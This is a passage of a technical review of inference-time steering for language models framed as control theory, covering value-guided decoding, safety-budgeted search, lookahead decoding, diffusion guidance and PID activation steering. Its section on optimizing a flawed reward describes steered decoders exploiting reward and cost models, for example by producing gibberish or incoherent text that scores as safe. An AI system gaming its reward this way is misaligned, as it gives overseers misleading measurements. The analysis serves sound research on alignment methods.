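Their method, Q♯, learns the full distribution of final rewards for the base model's completions of a given prefix and next token. That distribution gives the exact value for any α, so changing the steering strength requires no retraining. For math problems the reward is 1 or 0, so the method only has to learn the probability of a correct answer. Q♯ trains in rounds, an approach that Oertell and colleagues later adapted to diffusion models. Without these rounds, the training data could be badly unrepresentative, because some samples can be up to exp(R/α) times as common under guidance as in data from the base model, where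 R is the range of the reward.

The main experiments used a value network with 1 billion parameters to steer Llama 3 and 3.1 models with 8 billion parameters. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, and MATH contains competition problems.

| Model and test | Accuracy, unsteered | Accuracy, controlled decoding | Accuracy, Q♯ | KL, controlled decoding | KL, Q♯ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 69.1% | 77.8% | 78.4% | 6.4 | 2.7 |
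| Llama 3.1, GSM8K | 82.9% | 84.5% | 85.1% | 7.4 | 3.7 |
| Llama 3, MATH | 25.4% | 24.9% | 27.1% | 15.3 | 7.1 |
| Llama 3.1, MATH | 43.9% | 45.3% | 46.7% | 26.8 | 8.7 |

Q♯ beats controlled decoding by at most 2.2 points, but it needs half the divergence or less, as the theory predicts. Taking the most common answer among eight unsteered samples improves Llama 3.1 on MATH far more than steering does, from 43.9% to 57.0%, but it uses eight times as much compute for generation. The same 1-billion-parameter network design for steering also raised a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model from 60.6% to 63.1%.

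Zhou and colleagues prove that the guided model approaches the optimum as the number of rounds grows, provided that the network can represent the true reward distribution. I wouldn't read much into the size of the bound, because it grows with the number of possible tokens, and for right-or-wrong rewards one of its terms can reach one over the base model's lowest chance of success. Unlike the practical algorithm, the analyzed one inserts a random token where the base model takes over from the guided model.

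### Following the value function's gradient

Kong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Representation Editing*, built RE-CONTROL, which edits the model's internal vectors. Their state consists of the attention data stored for earlier tokens and the last-layer vector o, from which the model computes the next token's scores. A network of two or three layers learns V(o), the expected final reward, from replies that the unsteered model wrote. During generation, a control vector u starts at zero and takes a few steps of size a up the gradient,

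u ← u + a ∇V(o + u),

and the model draws the next token from softmax(W(o + u)), where the matrix W turns vectors into token scores. The formal objective subtracts a penalty on |u|², but in practice only the small number and size of the steps keep u small. Unlike a fixed steering vector, u depends on the text so far, so this is closed-loop control.

Kong and colleagues suggest that RE-CONTROL does well because it is more flexible than changing token probabilities. I doubt this, because in the experiments the control u is added only to o, and W(o + u) = Wo + Wu. The edit only shifts the token scores by Wu, so it also reweights tokens. Controlled decoding can apply any reweighting, whereas RE-CONTROL can apply only those that a vector of a few thousand numbers can produce.

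The gradient is also an indirect guide. V(o) predicts how well the current text will turn out, and editing o doesn't change that text. A higher V(o + u) helps only if the shifted scores favor tokens that lead to better endings. V is trained only on unedited vectors, so its training doesn't enforce this.

The method still improved replies in the original tests. GPT-4 compared replies to 300 prompts with the replies that people had preferred in a dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. Vicuna-7B won 57.6% of these comparisons unsteered, 64.3% with a fixed steering vector, 74.6% with a prefix scorer and 75.6% with RE-CONTROL. The one-point lead over the prefix scorer is well within sampling error for 300 prompts. RE-CONTROL was much faster, taking 0.85 hours compared with 32 for the prefix scorer, though the difference depends on how the prefix scorer was implemented. Adding an instruction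 to be helpful and harmless raised RE-CONTROL's win rate to 80.3%.

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) later reported weaker results for RE-CONTROL in *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference Time*. On Alpaca-7B, a model without safety training, it raised the average reward only from 6.15 to 6.20 and left the share of safe replies at about 29.5%. RE-CONTROL competes with their own method, and they used different prompts and their own settings, so this doesn't refute the original result, but it does suggest that the gains are fragile.

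Follow-up work has focused on the value function. *Pref-CTRL* (2026) keeps the network and the gradient steps, and adds training terms that use the hidden states of preferred and rejected replies. *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (2025) criticizes the amount of training data required, citing 349,000 prompts for one dataset.

### A safety budget for every reply

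Ji and colleagues' own method, InferenceGuard, aims to enforce a hard limit on safety cost. In a *constrained* Markov decision process, the controller minimizes a task cost, such as unhelpfulness, while keeping a separate safety cost within a budget d. The usual formulation limits only the expected safety cost, so with d = 10, half the replies could cost 0 and the other half 20. A common way to solve such problems is to add a safety term to the objective, weighted by a Lagrange multiplier. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to decoding.

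Ji and colleagues instead require the total safety cost to stay within budget *almost surely*, meaning with probability one. Because replies have limited length and a finite vocabulary, there are finitely many possible replies, and one with probability zero is never generated. The requirement therefore applies to every reply the model can generate.

To enforce the limit, the method adds the remaining budget z to the state. It starts at d and shrinks as tokens incur safety costs. The controller incurs the ordinary task cost while z is positive, and a penalty n instead once the budget runs out. The full text already determines z, but tracking it separately means the value network doesn't have to compute it.

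Their theorem is that, in the limit as n goes to infinity, any optimal policy with finite expected cost stays within budget almost surely. This is because any positive chance of overspending would make the expected cost infinite. The supporting results assume that, for each finite n, the task cost is bounded, nonnegative and lower semicontinuous in the model's hidden state (it never jumps upward at a limit point), and that the transition probabilities vary continuously with that state.

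The guarantee depends mainly on the finite-cost condition, which holds only if the policy can find a reply within budget for the given prompt. Exact conditioning on a safe ending, as in the three-token example, gives the same guarantee under the same condition, because any token that cannot lead to a safe ending gets probability zero.

### From the theorem to the experiments

InferenceGuard approximates the optimal policy by search. It samples 128 continuations of 32 tokens, discards those that look unsafe, keeps the best of the rest and continues from there. One version applies the cost models directly to partial replies. The other adds a critic, a value network that predicts whether the finished reply will stay within budget and what its task cost will be.

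The tests used prompts from the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF on Alpaca-7B and on Beaver-7B, which already had safety training. A reply counted as safe if its total cost under a learned cost model was at most 10.

| Method | Alpaca: safe replies | Alpaca: average reward | Beaver: safe replies | Beaver: average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 29.5% | 6.15 | 75.9% | 5.83 |
| Best of 200 replies, with budget | 60.1% | 7.51 | 97.8% | 9.01 |
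| Beam search (128), with budget | 58.9% | 8.29 | 97.4% | 10.31 |
| InferenceGuard, no critic | 88.1% | 7.08 | 99.7% | 10.26 |
| InferenceGuard, with critic | 91.0% | 6.81 | 100% | 10.27 |

These results are strong, and on Alpaca no other method in the comparison came close without ruining the replies. The method was much slower, however, taking 71 seconds per reply on Alpaca instead of 1.1, and 39 on Beaver instead of 1.2. The 91% on Alpaca also falls short of "almost surely", since about one reply in eleven exceeded the budget as measured by the same cost model that guided the search.

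The guarantee doesn't hold with a finite number of candidates. If none of the first batch looks safe, the algorithm samples a second batch, with a penalty on tokens from the failed attempts, and then continues with whatever candidates it has. If 1% of continuations are safe and candidates are independent, a batch of 128 contains no safe candidate 28% of the time, and two such batches contain none 8% of the time. A simple fix would be to check the finished reply and replace it with a fixed refusal if it is over budget. As long as the refusal is within budget, the limit would then hold for any number of candidates, though the replies would be somewhat less helpful.

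With a learned cost model, the theorem still holds, but only for the cost model's scores. Suppose 70% of a base model's replies are harmful, and the cost model passes every harmless reply but also wrongly passes 5% of the harmful ones. A perfect search that returns a random passing reply would still return a harmful one about 10% of the time. Such errors can't be detected from the reported safety rates, because Ji and colleagues used the same cost model for training, search and evaluation. Ji and colleagues also leave open whether the guarantee extends to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards.

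### Optimizing a flawed reward

As noted in the last section, tilting cuts the odds of a bad output by a factor of exp(R/α). The same factor raises the odds of any output that the reward model overrates. Suppose one reply in 10,000 is gibberish that scores 1 point higher than everything else. With exact tilting, gibberish makes up 0.07% of the output at α = 0.5, about 1.5% at α = 0.2 and 69% at α = 0.1. Steering can therefore look fine over a wide range of strengths and then fail quite suddenly.

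Kong and colleagues saw something like this when they increased the size and number of RE-CONTROL's gradient steps. The reward rose at first and then fell. With more steps the reward recovered, but measures of the text's coherence and diversity dropped almost to zero. Their comparison on another model, Falcon-7B, shows a milder case. The prefix scorer achieved the highest average reward, 4.40 against 3.51 for RE-CONTROL, but GPT-4 preferred its replies to the reference only 49.6% of the time, against 58.0% for RE-CONTROL's.

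Mudgal and colleagues restricted their evaluation to KL divergences below 10 because models above that show clear signs of overfitting to the reward. Even within this range, steering for helpfulness and harmlessness made replies longer. When they added a penalty to keep length constant, the win rate fell, so some of the apparent improvement may have come from length.

A cost model can score incoherent text as safe because the text is harmless. The clearest example is in Ji and colleagues' comparison, which included ARGS, an older method that adds reward scores to token probabilities one token at a time. Guided by the cost model alone, ARGS reached a safety rate of 98.4% on Beaver but an average reward of 0.01. When asked about selling counterfeit goods, it began, "There are unfortunately been a significant and steady rise worldwide".

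Steering at high strength can fail because of the value function as well as the reward. On GSM8K, controlled decoding did worse than no steering when Zhou and colleagues weighted the value too heavily. The reward there was simply whether the answer was right, so the fault must lie in the value function. Q♯, which uses a different value and trains on guided text, was much more stable. Those remedies can't help when the reward is wrong, because a more accurate value function only steers the text more effectively toward the wrong target.

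## Looking ahead and replanning: model predictive control

Instead of learning a value function, a controller can run the model forward to see how a partial text will turn out, which takes no training but more computation. Model predictive control (MPC), a standard method in industry, does this at every step:

1. Simulate several possible futures over a short horizon.
2. Score each future.
3. Carry out only the first step of the chosen one.
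4. Observe the new state and start again.

Discarding the rest of the plan makes the control closed-loop, because each new plan starts from the state that actually arose. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token without looking ahead, while sampling whole answers and ranking them looks ahead to the end but makes only one choice.

Suppose an answer takes ten steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.8. A single attempt succeeds 11% of the time, and the best of eight whole attempts succeeds 60% of the time, given a perfect judge. If the controller instead draws eight candidates for each step and keeps a correct one, it succeeds more than 99.99% of the time and generates the same number of steps, 80. This advantage requires a judge that can detect a wrong step immediately. If mistakes show only several steps later, the controller has to simulate that far ahead,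 and the computation grows with the horizon.

### Predictive decoding

Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Myopic Generation of Language Models for Reasoning and Planning*, applied MPC to language models. Each step is a whole action, such as a line of a program or a household command. Their method, Predictive-Decoding, needs no training, and in its main version the score is the model's own probability for the simulated future. The rule for choosing the next step a is

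p_τ(a) ∝ p(a | history) · exp( E[P(a, future | history)] / τ ),

where P is the probability of a simulated continuation, or rollout, and τ is a temperature. In practice, the algorithm draws K rollouts, gives rollout k the weight exp(P_k/τ), picks one at random in proportion to the weights and carries out its first step. The main experiments used K = 8 and a horizon of five or six steps, usually with τ = 0.01. At that temperature, a rollout with P = 0.95 has about 150 times the weight of one with P = 0.90.

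The algorithm differs slightly from the formula because it exponentiates before averaging. With many rollouts, it chooses a in proportion to p(a)·E[exp(P/τ)], which matches the exact rule for controlled decoding. If every rollout ran to the end and a fixed reward for the finished answer replaced P, the output would approach the tilted distribution as K grew. No such convergence result applies with a six-step horizon.

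Two measurements support looking ahead. First, on 63% of GSM8K problems, Llama 3 8B with greedy decoding missed an answer that was more probable than its own by at least 0.01. It got 35% of those problems wrong, compared with 18% of the rest. Second, the first wrong step in a solution typically scored about as well as correct steps and became distinguishable only a few steps later. However, adding three steps of lookahead barely improved the calibration of the scores, and their correlation with human labels fell from 0.42 to 0.38, so the model's own probability is a weak indicator of correctness even with lookahead.

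| Model | Task | Plain decoding | Predictive-Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K (math) | 71.3% | 78.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | MATH (math) | 29.7% | 34.0% |
| Mistral 7B | GSM8K (math) | 53.4% | 66.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | HumanEval (code) | 44.3% | 57.3% |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | MBPP (code) | 38.6% | 34.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | ALFWorld (household tasks) | 19.4% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | PDDL (planning puzzles) | 35.0% | 38.3% |

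With the Llama models, these gains took about 22 times the compute of plain decoding in math, 26 times in code and 52 times in the agent tasks. A majority vote over eight ordinary answers did better on GSM8K (80.9%) with only eight times the compute, but worse on MATH (31.8%).

Lookahead did better with a separately trained reward model as the judge. On GSM8K, ranking eight whole answers gave 85.9% accuracy, while Predictive-Decoding reached 87.9% with four times as much compute and 89.9% with eight times as much. Accuracy from ranking tended to level off as the number of samples grew, so lookahead makes most sense when extra compute is available.

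The useful horizon depends on the task. On HumanEval, accuracy rose from 45.1% with one step of foresight to 57.3% with six. On GSM8K it rose only from 77.0% to 78.5%, so most of that gain probably comes from choosing among several candidates.

### Newer lookahead methods

*φ-Decoding* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) keeps the same loop but changes the score. The new score is the sum of how much a step raises the probability of the simulated future and how many other rollouts lead to a similar future. Once 70% of the rollouts agree, the model finishes the answer without lookahead. Averaged over six reasoning benchmarks, Llama 3.1 8B scored 44.9% with plain decoding, 57.0% with Predictive-Decoding and 59.5% with φ-Decoding. Both lookahead methods used about 50 times the compute of plain decoding.

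These gains may be inflated, because the plain baseline scored only 70.3% on GSM8K, while Zhou and colleagues measured 82.9% for the same model. The lookahead also contributed less than the overall gains suggest. Without the simulated futures, φ-Decoding still averaged 56.6% with a fifth of the compute.

Lookahead can also lower accuracy. On AIME 2024, a contest with 30 problems, a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek R1 scored 37.8% unaided, 20.0% with Predictive-Decoding and 46.7% with φ-Decoding. Reasoning models often try a wrong path and then correct themselves, so preferring the most probable continuation may cut off useful exploration.

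*Martingale Foresight Sampling* (Li, He et al., 2026) derives its rules from martingale theory, the mathematics of fair games. Its algorithm favors steps that raise the expected score and stops looking ahead when no candidate is expected to raise it further. On the same Llama benchmarks, it averaged 60.2% with about a third less compute than φ-Decoding. The theorems apply to exact expectations, but the algorithm averages eight rollouts and uses a tuned pruning threshold, so the theorems don't guarantee its choices. Li and colleagues say the approach doesn't suit open-ended writing, which has no correct answer to converge on.

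Rollouts can run in parallel, so they often increase decoding time much less than they increase compute. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) simulates eight continuations for each of eight candidate tokens and is typically 2.5 to 3.5 times slower than ordinary decoding. *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* (Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues, 2025) avoids rollouts by approximating the language model's distribution over continuations with a hidden Markov model, which is simple enough that the method can sum over all continuations exactly. The method satisfied every syntactic constraint in the paper's tests. It also reduced toxicity, adding 14% to decoding time in the toxicity tests.

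### When the controller must also predict the world

An agent's actions affect the world outside the text, so the controller has to predict that world too. In Ma and colleagues' household tasks, the language model sometimes predicted an apple in a fridge that didn't contain one. The correlation between GPT-3.5's scores and human ratings was 0.13 without predictions of the future, 0.29 with the language model's predictions and 0.52 with those of an accurate simulator.

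Lu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths*, look only one step ahead. A language model predicts the result of each candidate action, an evaluator assigns a cost C from 0 to 100, and each candidate gets a weight proportional to exp(−C/λ). Another call to a language model sees these weights and chooses the action. Compared with the best possible action, the expected extra cost is at most

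(selection gap) + (coverage gap) + 2ε + λ log N,

where ε is the largest error in the predicted costs and N is the number of candidates. The selection gap is the cost of the final choice relative to the weighted average, and the coverage gap measures how much better the best action is than the best candidate. With their λ = 10 and four candidates, the last term alone is 14 points, and cost errors of 20 would add 40. The bound is therefore more useful for finding weaknesses than as a guarantee.

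On ALFWorld, the method raised Gemma 4's success rate from 20.1% with a standard agent without lookahead to 65.7%. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, Qwen 3.5 did slightly worse with the method than with the standard agent, 32.2% against 34.4%. The method also stores lessons from past actions, so we can't attribute all the gains to lookahead.

A system can also use the predictions to block unsafe actions. *SafePred* (2026) predicts the risks of a computer-using agent's candidate actions and asks for a new action if the risks are too high. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of blocking with four models. Blocking improved safety adherence in digital workflows for all four, for example from 76.8 to 85.1 out of 100 for Qwen 3.5. In household tasks, though, the rate of confirmed safe success fell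 for three of the four. Token use rose about sixfold in the workflows and threefold in the household tasks.

Safety predictions also became much less reliable over longer horizons, so extending the horizon can make an agent's plan worse. Some of the safety gains remained even when Zhao and colleagues corrupted the predictions, so part of the benefit may come just from making the agent reconsider.

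### Choosing among random steps in diffusion

*Symbolic Music Generation with Non-Differentiable Rule Guided Diffusion* (Huang et al., 2024) uses lookahead to make a diffusion model for piano music follow rules that gradients can't enforce. One rule sets the number of notes above a volume threshold. A tiny change in volume almost never changes this count, so its gradient is zero nearly everywhere. Another rule fixes the chord progression, which outside software has to identify.

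The optimal drift for a diffusion model, σ²∇log h, seems to require a gradient. Path-integral control estimates it from simulated random paths instead. For a small step δ,

u* δ = σ√δ · E[exp(r/α) ε] / E[exp(r/α)],

where ε is the fresh noise in the next step and the averages run over endings that the uncontrolled model produces. Suppose ε can be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the resulting endings have average weights exp(r/α) of 3 and 1. The weighted average of ε is then (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5, so the control pushes the sample upward. The reward only has to be computable.

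Simulating many endings at every step would require too much computation, so their method, stochastic control guidance, uses two shortcuts. It draws n candidates for the next noisy sample and predicts the clean piece from each instead of simulating endings. It then keeps the candidate whose prediction violates the rule least instead of computing the weighted average, as if α were close to zero. Pandey and colleagues' controller also replans at each denoising step, but it needs a differentiable cost.

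| Method | Note-density error | Chord error | Pitch-histogram error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 2.49 | 0.83 | 0.018 |
| Classifier guidance | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.005 |
| Gradient of a network trained to imitate the rule | 1.26 | 0.41 | 0.001 |
| Stochastic control guidance, n = 16 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.003 |

The method did best on the two rules without usable gradients and was narrowly beaten on pitch, which has a usable gradient. Generating four pieces took 1,243 seconds, compared with 25 seconds without guidance. A sampler with 25 denoising steps instead of 1,000 cut the time to 41 seconds. The note-density error was then 0.43, still lower than that of classifier guidance, which took 48 seconds.

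Pieces guided by note density also matched the statistics of real music less well, with an overlap of 0.880 instead of 0.918. Keeping the best of 16 candidates can change the distribution of one step by a KL divergence of up to log 16 − 15/16, or about 1.84. Over the 750 guided steps, this bound adds up to nearly 1,400, compared with at most 1.84 for picking the best of 16 finished pieces. The actual divergence in the distribution of finished pieces may be far smaller, but the algorithm has no penalty to limit it.

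The first 250 steps ran without guidance because the predicted pieces were still nearly empty and all the candidates scored about the same. Guiding only the next 350 steps gave an error of 0.46, while guiding only the last 400 gave 1.30, so guidance matters most early, when the controller's scores are still poor.

### What keeps a replanning controller out of trouble

Replanning can lead to a state from which no sequence of inputs keeps the system within its limits. Suppose x(k+1) = 2x(k) + u(k), where u must lie between −1 and 1 and x between −5 and 5. At x = 1.5, a controller that looks one step ahead finds a permitted input. But even if it applies u = −1 at every step, the state goes to 2, 3, 5 and then 9, which is outside the limit, because doubling any state above 1 adds more than the input can subtract.

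Recursive feasibility means that if a permitted plan exists now, one will still exist after the next step. The usual way to ensure this is to make every plan end in a terminal set, a set of states where a known controller can keep the system forever. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains why this works. After the first input is carried out, the rest of the plan followed by one input from that controller is a permitted plan from the new state, provided the model is exact and the constraints don't change.

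Stability needs a suitable terminal cost F as well. Under the terminal controller, F must fall at each step by at least the running cost ℓ:

F(next state) ≤ F(x) − ℓ(x, u).

The best total cost then also falls by at least ℓ at every step, which, under mild conditions, brings the state to its target.

In the example, the largest possible terminal set runs from −1 to 1. *Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control* (2021) points out that a smaller one also shrinks the set of workable starting states. Perez, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints*, avoid the need for a terminal set by extending the plan with a short, heavily weighted tail. If the tail meets a local condition and its weight is large enough, the guarantee covers any state the controller can bring close to the target within the horizon.

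### Do text and images meet the conditions?

Model predictive control needs an accurate model of the system, and text generation meets this requirement unusually well. The language model is its own exact simulator, and nothing changes a token once the controller has chosen it, though new user messages and tool results still introduce disturbances. A diffusion model can also simulate the rest of its sampling exactly if the sampler fixes the noise in advance. However, a clean sample predicted partway through sampling can receive a different score from any final sample the model would actually produce.

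In text generation, the stop token provides a terminal set made up of finished replies. *Receding-Constraint Model Predictive Control using a Learned Approximate Control-Invariant Set* (2023) mentions that a terminal set can consist of resting states, and a finished reply is a resting state because no more tokens are added to it. The controller still has to reach a finished reply that is acceptable.

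Software can guarantee that a partial text can always be completed grammatically. *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (2026) describes a decoder that allows only tokens for which the grammar has a next state, and allows the stop token only when the text is complete. The guarantee holds if the grammar machine has no dead ends, but a length limit can break it. For example, if four brackets are open, each needs its own closing token, and only three tokens are left, the text can no longer be completed within the limit.

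Diffusion stops at a fixed time, so the controller has to reach an acceptable image by then, and long-run stability matters little. A suitable terminal cost is harder to find for both kinds of model. An exact value function would work, but a learned one has errors, and the probability of a six-step rollout has no proven relation to the quality of the finished answer.

The last condition requires a permitted input at every step, but random candidates may not include one, as with InferenceGuard's batches. Because the simulator is exact, a language model controller can avoid this problem by keeping a backup. If a rollout reaches the end and passes the safety check, the controller writes the rollout's first step and stores the rest as the backup. It then switches only to another complete rollout that passes and scores higher. A passing ending is therefore always available, so the finished text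 passes and scores at least as high as the first passing rollout.

Predictive-Decoding also stores old rollouts, and reusing them raised its HumanEval score from 49.4% to 57.3%. But these rollouts cover only a few steps and the algorithm picks among them at random, so they provide no such guarantee. A diffusion sampler could store the noise for a complete ending, though each new rollout would take up to as much compute as a full generation.

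### When a refusal is a safe ending

The backup scheme needs a first passing rollout, and the obvious candidate is a fixed refusal, as suggested for InferenceGuard. The software must be able to insert the refusal whatever probabilities the model assigns, and enough tokens must remain for it. A refusal can replace the whole reply if the system holds the reply back until it is finished, but if the system shows each token immediately, a refusal after the third step of a dangerous recipe leaves the first three steps on the screen. A stop token has the same problem, so stopping is safe only if the text so far is harmless on its own.

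Even a clean refusal applies to only one reply, because the user's next message starts a new problem. A refusal also counts as safe only if the definition of harm excludes the consequences of withholding help, such as when someone asks what to do about an overdose.

For agents, *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) defines failure by outcomes in the world instead of by the text the agent generates. An agent steering a car can't make the car safe by declining to continue, and one that stops halfway through moving files may leave them in a worse state than if it had finished or never started. In such cases, the terminal set has to consist of safe states of the world, and the controller needs a recovery policy that can reach them.

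## Activation steering as feedback control across layers

Activation steering adds a vector to the model's activations as they pass through the layers. It does this within a single run, so it needs almost no extra computation, whereas lookahead runs the model many times for each step it chooses. Activation steering is usually open-loop, because it adds the same vector for every text. Feedback can enter between layers, between tokens or, when the model controls a robot, through measurements of the robot's movement.

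### Steering vectors

Suppose a developer wants less toxic text. The developer runs the model on a set of toxic texts and a set of harmless ones, records the activations after layer k and subtracts one average from the other:

r(k) = (mean activation on harmless texts) − (mean activation on toxic texts).

During generation, the software adds a multiple of the steering vector r(k) to the activations at layer k. If the harmless mean is (3, 1) and the toxic mean is (1, 2), the steering vector is their difference, (2, −1), and at strength 0.5 it changes an activation of (1.5, 2.5) to (2.5, 2). Real activations have thousands of entries. The method relies on the hypothesis that a trait such as toxicity corresponds roughly to one direction in activation space, and that different traits have nearly perpendicular directions, so changing one trait mostly leaves the others unchanged.

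Turner and colleagues introduced this version, Activation Addition, in 2023. Directional Ablation, by Arditi and colleagues, instead removes an activation's component along r(k). Mean Activation Transport (Mean-AcT), by Rodriguez and colleagues, can compute its vectors one layer at a time. It steers the toxic texts at the first layer, uses the difference that remains at the second layer as that layer's vector, and so on.

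The order matters because a correction at one layer carries over to the next. Suppose the activations for toxic texts start 1 unit away from those for harmless texts, each layer shrinks the difference by 10%, and the developer measures every difference in the unsteered model. Adding the full vector at the first layer removes the whole difference. The second vector then shifts the activations by another 0.9 units, and after ten layers they are about 3.1 units past the harmless ones. Computing the vectors in sequence avoids this, as does steering at only one layer.

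### The proportional-controller argument

A proportional controller applies an input proportional to the current error. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* argues that all three steering methods are proportional controllers, with the layers as time steps.

Let e(k) be the average difference between harmless and toxic activations at layer k, with steering applied only to the toxic texts. To first order, a layer multiplies a small difference by its Jacobian, the matrix of its first derivatives. Averaging over texts gives

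e(k+1) = A e(k) − A u(k) + w(k),

where A is the average Jacobian and u(k) the steering vector. The disturbance w(k) comes partly from the variety of the texts. Each text has its own error and its own Jacobian, and these don't average out neatly. The rest of w(k) is the curvature that the first-order approximation ignores.

If u(k) = Kp e(k), with a fixed gain Kp, this becomes

e(k+1) = (1 − Kp) A e(k) + w(k).

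The label "proportional" fits sequential Mean-AcT well. It fits Activation Addition less well, because that method uses differences measured in the unsteered model, which no longer equal the error once steering has begun. Directional Ablation is proportional in a stronger sense, because the size of its correction depends on the text being generated.

In a one-dimensional example with A = 0.9, Kp = 0.5 and a constant disturbance w = 0.1, each layer multiplies the error by 0.45 and adds 0.1, so the error settles at a steady-state error of 0.1/0.55, or about 0.18. A purely proportional controller can't remove this error, because at zero error the input would also be zero and nothing would oppose the disturbance. With Kp = 1, the controller cancels all the error carried over from the previous layer, but the new disturbance of 0.1 remains.

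The standard remedy is a PID controller, which adds an integral term and a derivative term:

u(k) = Kp e(k) + Ki [e(0) + … + e(k−1)] + Kd [e(k) − e(k−1)].

The integral term keeps growing while any error persists, and it can stay nonzero after the error is gone. In the example, Ki = 0.1 removes the steady-state error. The accumulated sum settles at 1.11, which gives a constant push of 0.111, and the next layer shrinks this to the 0.1 needed to cancel w. However, the sum overshoots before it settles, so the error swings below zero before it dies out. The derivative term is meant to damp such swings by opposing rapid changes.

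| Layer | Error, Kp = 0.5 | Error, also Ki = 0.1 | Error, also Kd = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.22 | −0.03 | 0.00 |
| 7 | 0.18 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| 12 | 0.18 | −0.04 | −0.06 |
| 20 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In this example the derivative term makes the overshoot slightly larger, −0.113 compared with −0.106 without it, because it slows the initial fall and gives the integral more time to build up. The paper has a theorem that the derivative term never increases the first overshoot, but the proof assumes that the two controllers have reached the same error and accumulated sum, which they generally haven't. The derivative term does substantially reduce overshoot in the paper's simulations, so whether it helps depends on the gains and the system.

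### What the theorems require

The result for proportional control is sound. Suppose no layer's average Jacobian stretches any vector by more than a factor M, and Kp lies within 1/M of 1. Then q = M|1 − Kp| is below 1, and

size of e(k) ≤ q^k × (size of e(0)) + W/(1 − q),

where W bounds the disturbance. This is input-to-state stability. The condition is strict for a real model. The range of integral gains that the paper reports for Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, implies an M of about 7.4, so the guarantee covers only proportional gains between about 0.86 and 1.14. The experiments also include a gain of zero, and steering still reduced toxicity there, so the condition isn't necessary in practice.

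For the integral term, the paper's stability condition is q + M·Ki < 1, but the proof contains a sign error, and these norm bounds don't guarantee stability. With A = −0.9 and the same gains as before, q + M·Ki is 0.54, yet the error grows by about 6% per layer. The integral term works only if the layers roughly preserve the direction of the error. The paper reports that the real models it tested do this on average, which makes stability plausible, but the theorem doesn't prove it. The theorem for the full PID controller assumes a stable integral loop, so it has the same gap.

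Even in a stable loop, the integral term cancels only the part of the disturbance that steering can affect. The steering vector is added before the layer, so A multiplies it before it affects the next error. If A's output never has a component in some direction, no steering vector can correct a disturbance in that direction. Suppose A multiplies the first of two coordinates by 0.9 and the second by 0, and the disturbance w is (0.1, 0.1). The integral term can remove the error in the first coordinate, but the error in the second stays at 0.1 whatever the controller does.

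Transformer layers add an update to their input, so they probably wipe out few directions completely. A bigger problem is that A and w differ from layer to layer. The accumulated sum that cancels the disturbance at layer 10 is wrong for layer 11, so the integral term lags behind the value it needs. The paper includes this lag in its error bound, and the error reaches zero only if A and w stop changing.

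### What "steady state" means in a finite network

Gemma2-2B has 26 layers and Llama3-8B has 32. In the scalar example, the integral term had corrected for the disturbance by layer 20, so networks of this depth can be deep enough for a fast controller. But trained layers perform different computations, and the disturbance may not settle to a constant value.

The paper's simulations measured how much of the average error still pointed in its original direction. In a randomly initialized network with 150 layers, proportional control left a clear plateau, while adding the integral term brought the measure close to zero after a large overshoot. Such a network is useful for observing a steady state, but it is not much like the models people use. The paper reports the same pattern in Qwen2.5-3B, which is stronger evidence because that model is trained.

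For steering, the long-run error matters less than the error at the layers that shape the next token, and nobody knows in advance which layers those are. The paper acknowledges this and recommends reducing the error quickly while limiting overshoot. In the example, the integral term would help little if the next token were determined at layer 2, where the error is 0.26 with the term and 0.35 without it. It would help more at layer 12, where the error is −0.04 with the term and 0.18 without it.

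### Toxicity tests

The main test used 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings that models often continue with toxic text. A classifier and a separate language model judged the results. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model and method | Toxic, by classifier | Toxic, by language model | Perplexity on Wikipedia | MMLU |
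|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B, unsteered | 4.17% | 13.42% | 13.98 | 53.1 |
| Activation Addition | 3.96% | 13.43% | 14.69 | 53.0 |
| Mean-AcT, not sequential | 1.12% | 5.20% | 14.53 | 51.7 |
| Mean-AcT, sequential | 0.68% | 3.23% | 14.92 | 51.8 |
| PID | 0.51% | 2.90% | 15.22 | 51.3 |
| Llama3-8B, unsteered | 5.80% | 15.00% | 9.06 | 65.3 |
| Activation Addition | 5.57% | 15.73% | 9.71 | 65.5 |
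| Mean-AcT, not sequential | 1.78% | 6.56% | 9.36 | 64.4 |
| Mean-AcT, sequential | 1.21% | 5.09% | 9.83 | 64.2 |
| PID | 0.72% | 4.36% | 9.56 | 64.5 |

PID steering cut toxicity about eightfold as measured by the classifier, and by a factor of 4.6 on Gemma and 3.4 on Llama as measured by the language model. Most of the reduction comes from sequential Mean-AcT, which is the proportional controller. On Gemma, adding the integral and derivative terms lowered toxicity from 0.68% to 0.51%, or by about two prompts in a thousand. No baseline other than sequential Mean-AcT got below 0.74% on Gemma or 1.60% on Llama. If the ten runs behind each average are independent, the difference between PID and sequential Mean-AcT on the classifier's measure is about two standard errors on each model, so it is probably real but small.

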